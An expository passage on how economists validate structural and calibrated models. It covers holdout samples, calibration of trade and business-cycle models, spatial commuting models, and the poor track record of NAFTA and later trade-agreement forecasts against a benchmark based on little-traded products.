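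This calculation assumes the models pass or fail independently. If the 20 are small variations on one model, they will tend to pass or fail together, and the chance that at least one passes falls toward 5 percent. If the models must also pass a second test on new data, the chance that any of the 20 wrong models passes both is just under 5 percent, as long as nobody revises the models between tests.

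Todd and Wolpin (2002), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, say that modelers commonly choose a final version by checking how well earlier versions matched particular statistics in the data. A good fit to those statistics is therefore weak evidence for the model. They note that statistical work without a structural model has the same problem.

### Two tests by Keane and Wolpin

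In 1997 Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin published a structural model of young men's choice of occupation, estimated on American men aged 16 to 26 between 1978 and 1988. They then forecast the occupations of men from the same and nearby generations at ages 27 to 44, from 1989 to 1995, and compared the forecasts with data from a different survey.

The structural model forecast white-collar employment better than a nonstructural model did, but blue-collar employment worse. A version of the structural model in which young men ignored the future gave forecasts that were not credible. So the test ruled out a bad model but didn't show which of the two better ones was best. Todd and Wolpin suggest this is because occupations change strongly with age and the model has age trends built in, so a test on older men may not separate good models from mediocre ones.

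To get data from a different policy without waiting for a reform, Keane and Wolpin based their next test, *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation* (2005), on the differences in welfare benefits among American states. They estimated their models on women in California, Michigan, New York, North Carolina and Ohio, and held out Texas because it was by far the least generous. Between 1967 and 1990, a Texas mother with one child and no earnings could get an average of $377 a month, compared with $654 in Michigan, in 1987 New York dollars.

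In the structural model, a woman decides every six months from the age of 14 whether to study, work, marry, become pregnant or claim welfare. She considers how each choice will affect her later wages, marriage prospects and benefits. The competing models were four versions of a multinomial logit, a statistical formula that turns a woman's characteristics and circumstances into a probability for each option. The logit that did best had a separate constant for each state, to absorb lasting differences between states.

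All five models fitted the five states about equally well, but their results for Texas varied more. Keane and Wolpin then asked what would happen if the five states adopted Texas's benefits. The table gives the percentage of black women aged 22 to 25 on welfare.

| | Actual | Logit with state constants | Structural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five states | 26.9 | 23.9 | 24.9 |
| Texas | 7.8 | 9.1 | 13.0 |
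| Five states with Texas benefits | unknown | 57.9 | 20.4 |

The logit's prediction for Texas was closer to the actual outcome, yet the model implied that cutting benefits would more than double the share of women on welfare. This may be because it includes state constants, so its estimate of the effect of benefits comes mostly from changes over time. If states cut benefits when many people were claiming, low benefits and high claims would go together in the data.

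The logit's success in Texas was also partly accommodation, because a model with state constants needs one for Texas, and Keane and Wolpin estimated it from the Texas data. With that constant, the logit predicted the level of welfare use well, but its prediction of the policy's effect was absurd.

Another logit failed in Texas itself. It replaced the state constants with each state's averages of five features of its benefit rules. Because there were five averages and only five states, the formula could match almost any differences among the states. Its typical error for welfare use among white women was about 1 percentage point in the five states and about 82 points in Texas, where 0.4 percent of these women received welfare. No measure of fit within the five states had indicated that the formula would fail in Texas.

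Keane and Wolpin expected lower benefits to reduce welfare use, to raise work by no more than welfare use fell, and not to reduce schooling. The predictions of the two remaining logits also violated at least one of these expectations. Only the structural model's predictions met all three, and Keane and Wolpin judged that model the most useful for policy.

That last test was much harder for the logits than for the structural model. Keane and Wolpin explain that the structural model's economic assumptions keep its predictions within those limits. The model could hardly have failed, so by Mayo's standard the test was not a severe one for it. The test is good evidence against the logits, but most of the independent evidence for the structural model comes from Texas. There it predicted a large drop in welfare use among black women, though it overstated how many remained on welfare.

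### Is it worth holding data out?

Held-out data can't help estimate the model. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2012), in *On the Use of Holdout Samples for Model Selection*, start from the fact that holdouts are wasteful from a Bayesian point of view. A Bayesian gives each model a weight that depends on the probability it assigns to all the data, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters. A flexible model spreads probability over many possible outcomes, which lowers its weight even without a holdout.

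Suppose ten towns tax coffee and sales drop sharply in eight of them. Under one model, every town had an even chance of a sharp drop. Under a second model, the chance is the same in every town but could equally well be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The ten results are 2.1 times as probable under the second model, which is modest evidence in its favor.

Now suppose an economist looks at the results first and then proposes a model in which the chance is 80 percent. The results are 6.9 times as probable under this model as under even chances. The evidence looks more than three times as strong as before only because the economist took the 80 percent from the results. Schorfheide and Wolpin argue that changing a model in response to the data is likely to exaggerate its fit in this way.

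With a holdout, the economist might see only seven of the ten towns, six of them with sharp drops, and propose that a town has a six in seven chance of a sharp drop. Two of the other three towns have sharp drops. These results are 0.84 times as probable under the proposed model as under even chances. The holdout removes the exaggeration, but three towns provide very little information about whether the model is right.

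Schorfheide and Wolpin suggest that holdouts may be justified because a modeler who expects a test on unseen data has less reason to exaggerate the fit. They say this works in principle. In practice, the modeler must be unable to see the holdout, and economists often use public surveys that anyone can download. Keane and Wolpin had the Texas data all along, so readers have to trust that it did not influence the structural model.

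Their study also suggests that the way economists choose a holdout can matter more than its size. The logit that missed by 82 points fitted the five states as well as its rivals did, so holding out a random tenth of the women there would probably not have revealed the problem. They found it by holding out one state with very different benefits.

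## Calibration and what a calibrated fit shows

Keane and Wolpin estimated their models from the recorded choices of thousands of women. Economists who build large models of trade or of a whole economy more often calibrate them. They take some parameters from outside studies and choose the rest so that the model reproduces certain facts, usually the accounts of a single base year. Dawkins, Srinivasan and Whalley, in *Calibration*, contrast this with estimation: a calibrator calculates the parameter values that agree with the data exactly, while an econometrician infers them statistically. (Weather forecasters use the word differently, and call a forecaster well calibrated if it rains on about a quarter of the days given a 25 percent chance of rain.)

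### Calibrating a trade model

Kehoe and colleagues describe the standard procedure for trade models, which has four steps.

1. The modeler collects the base year's national accounts and input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others and from abroad.
2. The modeler sets every price in the base year to one. This only fixes the units. If firms paid $600 billion in wages, the model economy has 600 billion units of labor that cost a dollar each.
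3. The modeler takes from other studies the elasticities that describe how easily buyers switch between imports and domestic goods.
4. The modeler solves for the remaining parameters, which are mostly shares. If 70 percent of what bakeries pay for labor and capital goes to labor, labor gets a weight of 0.7 in the formula for baking.

After calibration, the model reproduces the base year exactly. To predict the effect of a trade agreement, the modeler lowers the tariffs, solves for the new prices and quantities, and compares them with the base year.

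Economists chose this procedure partly because the models are large. One widely used database covers 140 countries and 57 industries. A model that used all of it would need a share parameter for every combination of buying country, selling country and industry, more than a million in total. Nobody has enough data to estimate so many parameters together, and if economists estimated the equations one at a time, the solved model would not match the accounts.

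### One base year, two forecasts

Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on shoes. Imports account for $20 million of this, including a 10 percent tariff that the government plans to remove. The modeler assumes that total spending on shoes, the price of domestic shoes and the price that foreign sellers receive will all stay the same.

Buyers treat foreign and domestic shoes as similar but not identical. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily they switch: if imports become 1 percent cheaper relative to domestic shoes, the ratio of imported to domestic pairs rises by about σ percent. In the usual formula, the import share of spending is

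s = a·p^(1−σ) / [a·p^(1−σ) + (1 − a)],

where p is the price that buyers pay for imports relative to domestic shoes, and a is the share parameter. In the base year p is one, so the formula reduces to s = a. The modeler sets a to 0.20 and matches the base year exactly, whatever the value of σ.

Without the tariff, p falls to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If σ is 2, the import share becomes 0.22/1.02, or 21.6 percent. If σ is 8, it becomes 0.390/1.190, or 32.8 percent.

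| | σ = 2 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Import share in the base year, actual | 20% | 20% |
| Import share in the base year, model | 20% | 20% |
| Import share without the tariff | 21.6% | 32.8% |
| Change in pairs imported | +19% | +80% |
| Change in sales of domestic shoes | −2% | −16% |

The fit would still be perfect if the modeler set the price before the tariff, rather than the buyers' price, to one. Buyers would then pay 1.10, and the share parameter would be 0.216 with the lower elasticity and 0.328 with the higher one. Both versions would still give a base-year share of exactly 20 percent, because the modeler chooses the share parameter to match that share, whatever the elasticity.

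The base year therefore supports neither forecast because, in Worrall's terms, the modeler has already used its data to construct the model. Economists need data on how trade has responded over time to changes in its costs to estimate the elasticity, and Kehoe and colleagues note that the estimates are sensitive to the method. This uncertainty matters because calibrated trade models with standard elasticities have predicted poorly which industries would grow after trade agreements, as the next section describes.

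### Kydland and Prescott's computational experiment

Macroeconomists calibrate mostly to averages over decades. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott popularized the method in the 1980s and explain it in *The Computational Experiment* (1994). Because economists cannot experiment on a real nation, they build an artificial economy in a computer, let its people do what is best for themselves, and record what happens.

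Kydland and Prescott asked how much the American economy would have fluctuated after the Second World War if changes in technology had been the only disturbance. In their model, households choose how much to work and save, and firms combine labor and capital using technology that improves at random rates. They set the parameters mainly from long-run facts. For example, they set the weight of labor in production from labor's average share of total income. Hours worked per household were about the same as four decades earlier, although real wages had risen a lot, which suggests that the elasticity of substitution between consumption and time away from work is near one. If it were much higher, people would have worked more as their wages rose, and if it were much lower, they would have worked less.

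The computer then draws random changes in technology and generates many artificial histories. Kydland and Prescott estimated the size of these changes from the part of output growth that labor and capital do not explain. The variance of output in the model was 55 percent of the actual variance.

This fit means more than the fit of the shoe model because Kydland and Prescott did not choose the parameters to reproduce the fluctuations. They argued that it would make no sense to choose parameters to maximize the share that technology accounts for. That share rose from 55 to almost 70 percent when they let people's past leisure affect how much they enjoy leisure now. Although this version fitted better, they kept the lower figure because there was little independent support for such preferences.

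But the answer depended heavily on how people in the model change their hours. In the original version, everyone works a little more or a little less. Gary Hansen built a version in which people either have a job or don't, and it fluctuated as much as the real economy. In 1991 Kydland and Prescott let both the number of workers and their hours vary. Technology then accounted for about 90 percent of the variance if people could move in and out of work at no cost. When they added a cost, set to match the actual mix of changes in jobs and hours, the figure was 70 percent. They also found that several other changes to the model, such as wage contracts and differences between people, barely moved their estimate. Even so, long-run averages alone left the answer anywhere between about half and all of the fluctuations, and Kydland and Prescott needed a fact about short-run behavior to narrow the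 range.

Kydland and Prescott compare a calibrated model to a thermometer. The maker marks 0 where the mercury stands in ice water and 100 where it stands in boiling water, and relies on the theory that mercury expands almost evenly in between. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows what the shoe model lacks. That model has been fitted at only one point, like a thermometer marked only at 0, which reads correctly in ice water however its maker spaces the other degrees.

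Kydland and Prescott preferred to ask whether a model imitates the relevant features of reality, and then to add a missing feature and see whether the answer changes. They saw little use in statistical tests of whether a model is true. Every model is an abstraction and therefore false, so with enough data a test will almost surely reject it. They suggested an "ultimate test": "did the economy behave as predicted, given the policy rule selected?"

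### Hansen and Heckman's objections

Calibrators often say that they take their parameters from studies of individual people and firms. In *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration* (1996), Lars Hansen and James Heckman doubted that these studies offer a ready supply of suitable numbers. They also wanted calibrators to report routinely how uncertain the parameters are and how much the results depend on the form of the model.

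A parameter borrowed from another study can have the same name as one in the model but measure something different. Suppose a town has 100 adults, and 50 of them work 40 hours a week. Wages rise by 10 percent for a year. The people who already have jobs work 2 percent longer, and two more people take jobs. Total weekly hours rise from 2,000 to about 2,122, or 6 percent. A study of people who already had jobs will find an elasticity of 0.2, while the elasticity for the whole town is 0.6. If a macroeconomist puts 0.2 into a model in which everyone is alike and always employed, the model will predict a third of the actual response, even though the study's estimate was correct.

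The example is close to what the data show. Kydland and Prescott report that changes in hours per worker make up only about a third of the quarterly fluctuations in total hours, and changes in the number of workers make up the rest. Chetty, Guren and colleagues note in *Are Micro and Macro Labor Supply Elasticities Consistent?* that macroeconomic models imply much larger labor supply elasticities than studies of individuals' hours do. Some economists, such as Gary Hansen, have built models in which people move in and out of work. These models help to explain the difference, but a modeler still has to choose the elasticity that fits the policy. A tax on overtime acts mostly on people with jobs, while a childcare subsidy may bring other people into work, so the town's elasticity of 0.6 would be wrong for the overtime tax.

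Browning, Hansen and Heckman (1999), in *Micro Data and General Equilibrium Models*, examine this mismatch in detail for two families of models. They criticize the evidence behind the numbers but stress that dynamic general equilibrium models are necessary for evaluating national policies.

The objection about missing tests is harder to answer. Hansen and Heckman point out that general equilibrium theory has few testable implications for a series of total quantities and prices, so a model can fit such a series without having the right mechanism. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt defend calibrated macroeconomic models but accept that data on the whole economy are not enough to choose between many models that give different answers to policy questions. They propose using data on individual people and firms, and facts about institutions, to decide between models.

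Kydland and Prescott describe a case in which two models could look equally good and disagree about policy. Ayşe İmrohoroğlu built an artificial economy in which people hold money as a precaution, because they can't insure against losing income. In another kind of model, people hold money to make purchases. İmrohoroğlu found that if an economist in her economy calibrated a purchase model to its data, the model would match the chosen facts but greatly underestimate the cost of inflation. She knew the true cost because she had built the economy herself. Kydland and Prescott called the result "surprising and bothersome", since they had found that such details usually don't matter as long as the main quantities and elasticities match. They had little confidence in using purchase models to judge how a central bank should stabilize the economy.

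A dispute over Kydland and Prescott's business cycle model shows how hard it is to say what counts as a failed test. In the model, hours worked and output per hour rise and fall together, with a correlation near 1, but in the American data the correlation is about zero. Bennett McCallum and others took this as evidence against the model. Kydland and Prescott replied that the model included only technology shocks, which they estimated cause 70 percent of fluctuations. Other shocks, such as changes in government purchases, move hours and productivity in opposite directions. If those shocks cause the other 30 percent, theory implies a correlation near zero, so Kydland and Prescott argued that the mismatch added to their confidence.

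The reply is logically sound, and the mismatch counts against anyone who thinks that technology explains everything. But it supports the 70 percent figure only if the remaining shocks are of the right kind and size, and Kydland and Prescott had not measured them. A critic could fairly ask what correlation they would have accepted as evidence against their answer.

The two camps agreed more than their argument suggests. Economists can test a model they know to be false by measuring how far its artificial histories lie from the actual one, and *Testing Calibrated General Equilibrium Models* (Canova and Ortega, 1996) reviews several methods based on such simulations. Kydland and Prescott already compared actual statistics with the range that their artificial histories produced. They also accepted that if plausible values of a parameter give very different answers, economists must measure it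 better before they can trust any of the answers. Hansen and Heckman thought calibration was useful for showing researchers which parameters are most worth measuring. By that standard, the shoe model is useful once it shows that the forecast depends on σ.

### Models that match everything

Trade economists often give a model enough free parameters to match the data in every year, not just a base year. Adão and colleagues call this "theory with numbers" and trace it to Shoven and Whalley's *Applied General-Equilibrium Models of Taxation and International Trade* (1984). It is now the prevalent approach in international trade and in spatial economics, the study of where people live and work.

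After a government removes a tariff, other things change too. A modeler who wants only the effect of the tariff does not need to explain those changes, so it is reasonable to let the free parameters account for them. But the fit is then no longer a test of the model. Suppose the import share is 25 percent a year after the shoe tariff ends. With σ at 2, removing the tariff should by itself have brought the share to 21.6 percent, so the modeler concludes that tastes moved toward foreign shoes and raises a from 0.200 to 0.233. With σ at 8, the share should have been 32.8 percent, so the modeler concludes that tastes moved toward domestic shoes and lowers a to 0.146. Both versions now fit both years perfectly, but one puts the effect of removing the tariff at 1.6 percentage points and the other at 12.8.

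Adão and colleagues suggest that this is why tests are much rarer in trade and spatial economics than in many other fields. A modeler can still test a model by checking whether the changes in taste it implies are correlated with the tariff cuts, as a later section explains.

Exact matching also reduces the information a modeler needs. To predict the new import share, the modeler needed only the old share, the change in price and σ, not the costs of making and shipping shoes. The same shortcut works in much larger models, because any set of parameters that produces the same base-year shares and has the same elasticities will give the same predictions. An error in a base-year share therefore carries through to the forecast.

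### Commuters in New York

Such errors are small when a share summarizes millions of purchases, but they can be very large when it summarizes the choices of a few people. *Spatial Economics for Granular Settings* (Dingel and Tintelnot, 2020) shows this using commuting between census tracts in New York City, which are neighborhoods of about 4,000 residents. About 2.5 million people lived and worked in the city in 2010, and there were 4.6 million possible pairs of home tract and work tract. Of these pairs, 85 percent had no commuters, and more than half of the rest had exactly one.

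The usual procedure gives every pair of home and work locations its own commuting cost, set so that the model reproduces the recorded number of commuters. If two people commute to an office district from one tract and one person commutes there from the tract next door, the model makes the first commute twice as likely, though the difference may be chance. If nobody commutes between two locations in the base year, the model predicts that nobody ever will.

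Dingel and Tintelnot compared this procedure with a much simpler model, in which commuting costs depend only on travel time by public transit. They tested both on 83 tracts where employment jumped between 2010 and 2012, often because a large employer moved in or expanded, as when Google bought a huge building in one of them. Given the increase in jobs, each model predicted where the additional workers would live.

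| | One cost for each pair | Travel time only |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to commuting in 2010 | Perfect | Rejected by a statistical test |
| Median slope of actual on predicted changes, 2010–2012 | −0.28 | 0.99 |
| Smaller average squared error | 3 tracts | 80 tracts |

A slope of 1 is ideal, and a negative slope means that commuting tended to grow least where the model predicted the most growth. This happened because small numbers drift back toward normal. A pair that happened to have three commuters in 2010 would often have fewer by 2012, as people moved house or changed jobs, while a pair with none could only gain. The exactly matched model instead predicted that a pair would grow in proportion to its 2010 count.

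Part of the noise, but not all of it, comes from the Census Bureau replacing people's actual home tracts with artificial ones to protect their privacy. Dingel and Tintelnot also simulated a city in which the travel-time model was exactly true and the data were unaltered. With the real number of commuters, the exactly matched model predicted the true changes with a median slope of 0.78, and its average squared error was about a hundred times that of the simple model. With 100 times as many commuters, the slope was 0.997.

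Exact matching has an advantage when the simple model misses real links. The largest flow in the city was 827 people who lived next to Columbia University and worked there, many of them in housing the university owns. The travel-time model predicted 70. When Dingel and Tintelnot grouped the tracts into 195 larger neighborhoods, with more than 50 people per pair, the two methods did about equally well. A compromise also worked, in which they smoothed the table of commuters by keeping only its 16 strongest patterns and then matched the smoothed table. The model then predicted 815 commuters at Columbia, and its median slope across the 83 tracts was 0.81.

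Another response is to keep the recorded shares but treat them as uncertain. *Measurement Error and Counterfactuals in Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models* (2023) describes a method that draws many plausible sets of true shares and repeats the policy calculation with each, which gives a range of predictions instead of a single number.

These remedies address noise in the base-year data but not the elasticities. Both New York models used the same commuting elasticity, so comparing them tested only how they filled in the shares. The shoe model would still give two different forecasts even if its import share were calculated from a billion purchases.

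### What calibration contributes

Calibration puts shoes, steel and wages in common units so that a model can add them up. It also requires that every dollar one person in the model spends goes to someone else. Because the modeler has to match the accounts, they cannot choose share parameters just to get the answer they want.

Above all, calibration gives the forecast a realistic starting point, which for some questions matters more than the elasticity. Without the tariff, the average price of shoes, allowing for buyers switching to cheaper ones, falls by 2.0 percent if σ is 2 and by 2.5 percent if σ is 8. If imports had been only 5 percent of spending, the average price would fall by 0.5 or 0.7 percent, respectively. A finance minister who wants to know roughly how much shoe buyers will gain can learn most of the answer from the base-year accounts.

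The owner of a domestic shoe factory, however, wants to know whether the industry will lose 2 percent of its sales or 16 percent. Evidence on that has to come from records of what buyers did when the price of imports changed, because the accounts contain none, however exactly the model reproduces them.

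## Trade agreements: predicted and actual changes in trade

Economists have compared the forecasts of several general equilibrium models with what happened after the reforms. The models predicted the effects of a Spanish tax reform well and those of trade agreements badly.

### Spain's tax reform of 1986

When Spain joined the European Community in 1986, it replaced several indirect taxes, including one on turnover at every stage of production, with a value-added tax on consumption. A team of economists had built a general equilibrium model to work out the effects. Three of them, Kehoe, Polo and Sancho, later compared the model's results with data for 1985 to 1987 in *An Evaluation of the Performance of an Applied General Equilibrium Model* (1994).

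The main question was what would happen to tax revenue. Kehoe's *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (2014) shows that the model predicted a rise in indirect tax revenue, net of subsidies, of 3.3 percent of GDP, while the actual rise was 2.4 percent. The model also predicted that tariff revenue would fall by 0.8 percent of GDP, and it fell by 0.6 percent. The correlation across five items of the public finances was 0.99, but this overstates the model's accuracy because one item was much larger than the others and the model only had to get that one roughly right.

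Consumer prices were a harder test of the model. In 1986 the world price of oil fell and a drought hurt Spanish farming, so the team also ran the model with both shocks included. The table gives percentage price changes for three of the nine groups of goods and services.

| | Actual | Reform only | Oil and drought only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.8 | −2.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 2.1 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
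| Transportation | −4.0 | 2.6 | −8.8 | −6.2 |
| Correlation with actual changes, all nine groups | | −0.08 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

When the simulation included both the tax reform and the oil and drought shocks, the model matched the pattern of prices closely, though its changes were too large by about half. But the shocks alone gave a correlation of 0.87, so the price results are much better evidence of how well the model handles an oil shock than of how well it handles a tax. No one could have made the combined forecast in 1985, because the shocks had not yet happened.

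### Three models of NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994. Tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico, which had averaged almost 9 percent in 1989, soon fell to near zero. Economists mainly used general equilibrium models to advise the three governments. Kehoe's evaluation, which found large errors, covered three of these models, one by Drusilla Brown, Alan Deardorff and Robert Stern, one by David Cox and Richard Harris, and one by Horacio Sobarzo.

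*Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models* (Fox, Shikher and Tsigas, 2015) compares the Brown-Deardorff-Stern forecasts with the growth of trade relative to GDP between 1989 and 2008. The model predicted that imports would rise by 2.3 percent in the United States, 4.2 percent in Canada and 34.0 percent in Mexico. The actual increases were 46.2, 58.2 and 64.2 percent. The model came closest for Mexico and ranked the three countries correctly by import growth. Some of this growth would have happened without NAFTA, a problem the next section discusses.

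The Sobarzo model did not even rank the industries correctly. Kehoe, who had worked on it with Sobarzo, compared its forecasts for 21 industries with the growth of Mexico's imports from its two partners, relative to Mexican GDP, between 1989 and 2009. The model predicted falls in nine industries, but imports rose in eight of them, by 50 to 576 percent. The largest increase it predicted was 20.7 percent, for nonelectrical machinery, where imports rose by 115.8 percent.

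Kehoe compared the predicted and actual rankings of industries using a weighted correlation, which gives large industries more influence than small ones. The correlation was −0.12, so the model's ranking had a weak negative relationship with the actual one. Kehoe reported in *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms* that the correlations for the NAFTA models of the early 1990s averaged about zero.

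### A benchmark from little-traded products

A correlation of zero between predicted and actual changes in trade would be excusable if no other method could have predicted better. To test this, Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl's *Using the new products margin to predict the industry-level impact* makes a benchmark prediction from the unexpected finding that, after a trade agreement, trade tends to grow fastest in products that the countries had hardly traded before.

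Canada's exports to Mexico before NAFTA fell into 1,855 categories. The six largest made up a tenth of the total value, and the smallest 1,326 together made up another tenth. The benchmark calculates the share of each industry's exports that belongs to this group of smallest categories, and predicts that industries with a higher share will grow more.

In metal products, for example, little-traded products made up 73 percent of Canada's exports to Mexico and 14 percent of those from the United States. The benchmark combined these shares with an estimate, based on pre-reform data, of how trade responds to tariffs. It predicted that exports would grow 238 percent for Canada and 90 percent for the United States; they grew 2,699 and 86 percent. Almost all of Mexico's imported metal products came from the United States, so the benchmark's forecast for the whole industry was close, at 91 percent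 against an actual 95. The Sobarzo model had predicted 9.5 percent. Across all 21 industries, the correlation between the benchmark's predictions and actual growth was 0.47.

The NAFTA result makes the benchmark look more predictive than it is, because Kehoe and Kim Ruhl had found the regularity in trade data for 1980 to 2005, which include NAFTA. The result is therefore partly accommodation, as the earlier section uses the term. The benchmark also ranks industries in the same order whichever tariffs an agreement cuts, or if there is no agreement. It forecasts growth but can't help a government decide which tariffs to cut. Its purpose is to show that information available beforehand could have identified many of the growing industries.

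### Four later agreements

To check whether only the models of the early 1990s were at fault, Kehoe and colleagues, in their review of quantitative trade models, tested the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP) model, which policy institutions such as the World Bank use widely. They tested it on two agreements that the United States made, with Chile in 2004 and Australia in 2005, and two that China made, with Chile in 2006 and New Zealand in 2008. Each agreement gives two tests, one for each country's exports to the other.

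For each agreement, they calibrated the model to 2004 data for three regions (the two partners and the rest of the world) and set tariffs between the partners to zero. They then compared the predicted growth of each industry's exports with actual growth from 2002 to 2015, starting in 2002 because trade often changes once governments announce an agreement. The table gives the weighted correlations.

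| Exporter and importer | GTAP model | Little-traded products |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Australia | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Australia to United States | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| United States to Chile | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chile to United States | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| China to Chile | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Chile to China | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| China to New Zealand | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| New Zealand to China | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.49 |

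The benchmark did better in all eight comparisons, though only barely for Chile's exports to China. This is better evidence for the benchmark than NAFTA was, because most of the growth came after the years in which Kehoe and Ruhl had found the regularity.

The average is much more robust than the individual rows. Measuring growth in logarithms, which reduces the influence of extreme cases, raises the model's correlation for American exports to Australia from 0.27 to 0.63, above the benchmark's. The model's average correlation is still only 0.10, against 0.44 for the benchmark.

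Kehoe and colleagues also left out two industries whose trade had changed for unrelated reasons: American petroleum exports to Chile, because of fracking, and Australian beef exports to the United States, because of mad cow disease. Including them lowers the benchmark's average to 0.35 and raises the model's to 0.07. With beef included, the model's correlation for Australian exports rises from −0.14 to 0.49, but for the wrong reason. The model predicted a surge in beef exports because the simulation abolished the American import quota, but the agreement left the quota largely in place, and the value of the exports rose because beef became more expensive worldwide.

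The same review examined a newer NAFTA model, published by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro in 2015 and calibrated to data from before the agreement. Its average correlation across the six pairs of exporter and importer was −0.01, against 0.33 for the benchmark. The model did very badly on trade between Canada and Mexico, with correlations of −0.46 and −0.68, but that trade is only about 1 percent of the total within NAFTA. Across the other four pairs, its average was 0.27, slightly above the benchmark's 0.24.

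Even a very high correlation can depend on one industry. When growth is measured in percentages, the correlation between the Caliendo-Parro model's predictions and the actual growth of American exports to Mexico is 0.96. Petroleum exports grew by more than 1,500 percent, and the model had predicted nearly 3,000 percent because its petroleum elasticity was over 50. Without petroleum, the correlation is −0.37.

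### A forecast published in advance

Economists ran or checked the models in these tests after the outcome was known. The US International Trade Commission published its forecast for the agreement between the United States and South Korea in 2007, five years before the agreement took effect. Rosnick and Baker (2016) checked the forecast in *Trade and Jobs* for the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank. For each of 38 industries, they extended the earlier trade trend to 2013–2015 and measured how far actual trade departed from it. They then regressed those departures on the predicted effects.

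They concluded that the forecast was clearly not a useful guide, but their results are less decisive. For exports, the slope in percentage terms was −7.1 with a standard error of 7.6, so the data could not distinguish a worthless forecast (a slope of 0) from a perfect one (a slope of 1). When they screened out extreme cases, the slope was 0.003 with a standard error of 0.12, which is good evidence of failure. For imports, the same screening gave a slope of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.3, which would be respectable, but the slope in logarithms was not distinguishable from zero. The trends are also doubtful because they run from 2006–2008 to 2009–2011, through the financial crisis.

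### NAFTA again, with better results

Fox and colleagues simulated NAFTA again and judged the models' predictions much more favorably. They used the GTAP model and a model based on the work of Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum, in which producers within an industry differ in productivity. They calibrated both to data from around 1990, then simulated removing tariffs and other trade barriers among the three countries. The table shows percentage growth in trade relative to GDP from 1989 to 2008. The correlations are for 32 industry-level trade flows.

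| | Actual | Brown-Deardorff-Stern | GTAP | Eaton-Kortum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports | 66.7 | 4.3 | 23.6 | 45.4 |
| Mexican exports | 120.3 | 50.8 | 79.4 | 130.4 |
| American exports | 39.2 | 2.9 | 11.0 | 24.0 |
| Correlation by industry | | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The GTAP model scores 0.86 here and about zero in the test of four later agreements, partly because the two tests measure different things. Fox and colleagues looked at import shares, such as Mexico's share of American textile imports. If Americans double their textile imports from every country, Mexico's share stays the same, so a test on shares ignores growth common to all suppliers. They also used eight broad manufacturing industries instead of up to 42 narrower ones, and left trade between Canada and Mexico out of the correlation because every model failed on it.

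The models may also have benefited from hindsight. The measurements of barriers other than tariffs date from 1999 to 2001, several years after NAFTA began, and the best model uses an elasticity of 8 that Eaton and Kortum published in 2002. The paper, a preliminary draft, shows that models of this type can reproduce the main shifts in market share after NAFTA, but not that anyone would have predicted those shifts in 1993.

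### Why did the forecasts miss?

The structure of the models could be wrong. Several NAFTA models drew on the new trade theory, in which firms make distinct varieties of a product and people everywhere buy some of each. *Trade Theory and Trade Facts* (Bergoeing and Kehoe, 2003) reports that Kehoe blamed this structure for the underprediction, and tests the theory by running it backward from 1990 to 1961.

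In its simplest form, the theory predicts that trade among rich countries, as a share of their income, equals manufacturing's share of income multiplied by an index of how evenly the countries divide their total income. The index rose from 0.66 to 0.83, but manufacturing's share fell from 0.29 to 0.22, so the predicted ratio fell from 0.196 to 0.184. The actual ratio of trade to GDP more than doubled. The calculation leaves out falling trade barriers, which Bergoeing and Kehoe suspected were the missing cause, so a model that includes tariff cuts might still predict the increase.

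By 2017 Kehoe and colleagues no longer thought the models' structure was the main problem, partly because similar models had worked for tax reforms. The Spanish evidence that they worked is fairly thin, because oil and drought contributed so much to the match in prices. But one part of the structure does seem to matter little, since removing the links through which industries buy from one another left the Caliendo-Parro model's average correlation almost unchanged.

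Modelers may also have put the wrong policy change into the model. An agreement can lower many costs besides tariffs, and these are hard to measure. Fox and colleagues put Mexico's average tariff on manufactured goods at 13.7 percent and its other barriers at the equivalent of a further 17.7 percent, so a model that removed only tariffs would leave out more than half of the change. But this doesn't explain the error in the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model, which also removed barriers other than tariffs and still predicted far too little trade.

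The elasticities could also be wrong. Fox and colleagues tested this directly by running the GTAP model three times, changing only the elasticities. Mexico's share of American textile imports actually rose by 292 percent.

| Elasticities in the GTAP model | Predicted rise in Mexico's textile share | Correlation, all 32 flows |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 | 70% | 0.83 |
| Standard values | 176% | 0.86 |
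| All 8 | 292% | 0.90 |

Raising the elasticities greatly changed the size of the forecast but barely affected the ranking. An elasticity of 8 was also too high for Canadian imports, where the model predicted changes in America's share that were about twice the actual ones. So no single elasticity suits every pair of countries.

This fits Kehoe and colleagues' preferred explanation, that trade responds more strongly to tariffs in industries with many little-traded products. In the shoe model of the previous section, a tariff cut raises a tiny trade flow by about the same percentage as a somewhat larger one. But real firms may spend less to reach their first customers in a foreign market than to reach later ones, as a model by Costas Arkolakis assumes, and small flows would then grow faster. To capture this, a model would need elasticities that differ by country pair as well as by industry,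 and Kehoe and colleagues knew of no applied model that allowed for that. The benchmark's success makes the explanation plausible, but it will remain uncertain until a model with such elasticities forecasts an agreement's effects well.

### What about welfare?

Most of these tests check predictions of which industries' trade will grow most. Governments also want to know whether an agreement will make people better off. Kehoe and Kehoe, in *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*, report that four teams' models predicted a gain of 2 to 5 percent of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1 percent for the United States and no noticeable gain for Canada. None of the correlations above tests these predictions.

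A model can misjudge which industries will grow and still be roughly right about the total gain. In a wide class of trade models, the gain when trade becomes cheaper depends on only two things, the share of spending that stays at home and the trade elasticity ε, which measures how strongly imports respond to trade costs:

new welfare / old welfare = (new home share / old home share)^(−1/ε).

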